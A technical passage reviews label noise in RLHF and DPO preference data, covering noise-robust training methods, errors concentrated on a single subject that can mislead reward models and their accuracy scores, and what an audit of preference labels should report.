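Suppose a rater is 93% reliable and the model alone gives the rater's recorded choice only a 10% chance of being correct. Together, these make the label 60% likely to be correct. If the model gives the choice a 1% chance, the label is only 12% likely to be correct. Training then weights each label by its probability of being correct, updates each rater's reliability and repeats the process. The method raised win rates by up to 7 points on two standard tests. Cao and colleagues prove that it finds the raters' true reliability, but only if the model's predicted preferences are already exactly right.

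*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for pairs without a clear winner. Its method mostly keeps a label, mostly reverses it or treats the pair as a tie, depending on how strongly the model agrees or disagrees with the label. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, its average win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0 reverses it, and one half ignores the pair. The trained model's win rate did not fall as they raised the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO with clean labels.

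They also prove a limit on how well any such method can work with one label per pair. Suppose a method knew the true margin of every pair, and half of the labels were reversed. It would still misjudge the label on a pair with a 90% preference at least 10% of the time, because one rater in ten would honestly choose the other response. Finding every reversed label among 10,000 pairs would require margins of roughly 9.2, or preferences of about 99.99%.

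*RLTHF* (2025) reports a simpler approach, in which the researchers reversed every label that their reward model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the researchers corrected more labels than they spoiled. The improvement does not show that 25% of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong, since the paper notes that wrong labels were mixed in with pairs that were hard to judge.

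### When the missed errors share a subject

The calculations so far treat errors as evenly spread over the dataset, but missed errors are concentrated where raters and detectors are weak. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs are about Japanese business etiquette, and all 700 missed errors are among them. The noise rate is still 7% overall, but 70% for the etiquette pairs and zero for the rest.

For an etiquette pair on which every expert would agree, only 30% of the stored labels favor the better response. The margin that fits these labels is log(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.85, so the reward model learns to score the worse response higher. More data of the same kind would make it learn this more reliably. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem mathematically, giving each example its own chance of error. Where that chance is high, the wrong labels determine what the model learns.

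Fewer errors can have the same effect on a subject with fewer pairs. If 140 errors fell among the 200 pairs on one subject, 70% of that subject's labels would be wrong, even though the overall noise rate was only 1.4%.

Test accuracy may even be higher for a model that has learned these errors. The table compares two reward models on test pairs with the same errors as the training data. Both are right on 90% of the pairs about other subjects. One is also right on 90% of the etiquette pairs, while the other always prefers the worse response in those pairs.

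| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **90% right about etiquette** | 90% | 84.4% |
| **Always wrong about etiquette** | 81% | 88% |

A developer choosing by measured accuracy would pick the worse model.

Robust DPO does not solve this if the developer uses the overall rate of 7%. It would train the model toward a probability of (0.3 − 0.07) / 0.86, or 27%, which is slightly further from the truth than the 30% in the labels. Robust DPO also makes each stored label change the model more, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) shows that in ordinary DPO and several adjusted versions, a wrong label keeps some influence however strongly the model disagrees with it.

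Methods that look for errors during training would probably fail here too, because they compare each label with what the model learned from similar labels. A rater who is 93% reliable overall might be right about etiquette only 30% of the time. Once the model had learned the wrong preference, Cao and colleagues' method would give the wrong labels a 97% chance of being correct, and the correct ones 85%. Pan and colleagues' method leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar examples, and here those would often be the correct ones. Luo and colleagues' proof requires that the first round of training already points in the right direction.

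*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance for each pair that its label is reversed. If that chance is above 50%, the method can train the model toward the opposite of the stored label, which is impossible with a single noise rate below 50%. But the method needs a good estimate of where the errors are, which an audit with knowledgeable adjudicators could provide. If the subject has few pairs, relabeling them may be simpler.

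### Experiments with systematic errors

Gao and colleagues compared purely random errors with two types of systematic error, both more common when the responses were close in quality. All three types did similar harm at the same noise rate, and they concluded that the rate mattered more than the type.

Wu found that the type of error mattered a great deal. One test reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, where the choice was closest, and another reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Reversing the close calls erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while reversing the clear ones left most of it intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently after the close calls were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear ones and 20% after a random 30%.

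The difference probably comes from how often the labels were wrong within each kind of pair. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, close pairs were more likely to be mislabeled, but the chance never exceeded 50%, so the labels for every kind of pair were still right on average. Wu reversed all the labels in the chosen group, as if raters had consistently preferred the worse response.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift" noise, which did little harm. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they changed every label. They changed a label by moving it one level up or down at random, which could turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The test therefore covers raters who misjudge how much better a response is, but not raters who choose the wrong one.

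Consistent errors occur in real preference data. Wu cites a scoring bug in the AI-labeled dataset UltraFeedback that people noticed only months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite earlier research showing that people are more likely to prefer responses that agree with the user's views. They suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, but they have not tested this and propose an audit that could. Averaging more labels would not remove such a shift, even if the raters worked independently.

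None of these experiments reversed the labels on a single subject and then trained a language model with the resulting reward model. The etiquette example follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, but we don't know how far the damage would spread to related subjects. A reward model that learned a false rule about Japanese meetings might apply it to Korean ones, or correct labels on similar subjects might limit the harm.

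### What to report beside the total

An estimate of missed errors should include its range and a breakdown by subject, because very different datasets can have the same total. In the earlier audit, 7 errors in a sample of 500 pairs gave an estimate of 136 missed errors. If those 7 errors concerned unrelated subjects, a noise rate of about 1.4% would be a fair description of the data.

Suppose instead that all 7 errors were in the 10 sampled pairs about etiquette. The estimated total would still be 136, but the estimated error rate for etiquette labels would be about 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 93%. The panel would have found no errors in the other 490 pairs, so probably at most about 0.6% of the labels on other subjects would be wrong. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but this result would justify checking more pairs about etiquette.

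The developer should also report the type of error, since slips are more likely than unnoticed false claims to be random. Adjudicators need to give two separate severity ratings, one for how much harm the wrongly preferred response could do and one for how much better the other response is. In Wu's experiment, reversed labels on close calls did the most damage to the reward model, so an error can matter even when the two responses are nearly equal in quality.

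For the invented dataset, a short report might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Known errors, all corrected | 260 |
| Estimated missed errors | 136 (95% interval 66 to 279) |
| Remaining noise rate | 1.4% (0.7% to 2.8%) |
| Subjects | 7 of 10 sampled etiquette labels wrong, 0 of 490 others |
| Types | 7 unnoticed false claims, no slips |
| Severity | 2 of 7 could cause serious harm, 3 of 7 were close calls |
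| Adjudication | Who judged the pairs, what they could look up and which rule they applied |
| Test set | Whether adjudicators have corrected its labels too |

The developer should add a second, wider range that allows for errors the panel missed. For a panel that finds 70% of errors, the earlier range of 95 to 398 means that about 1% to 4% of the labels are wrong.
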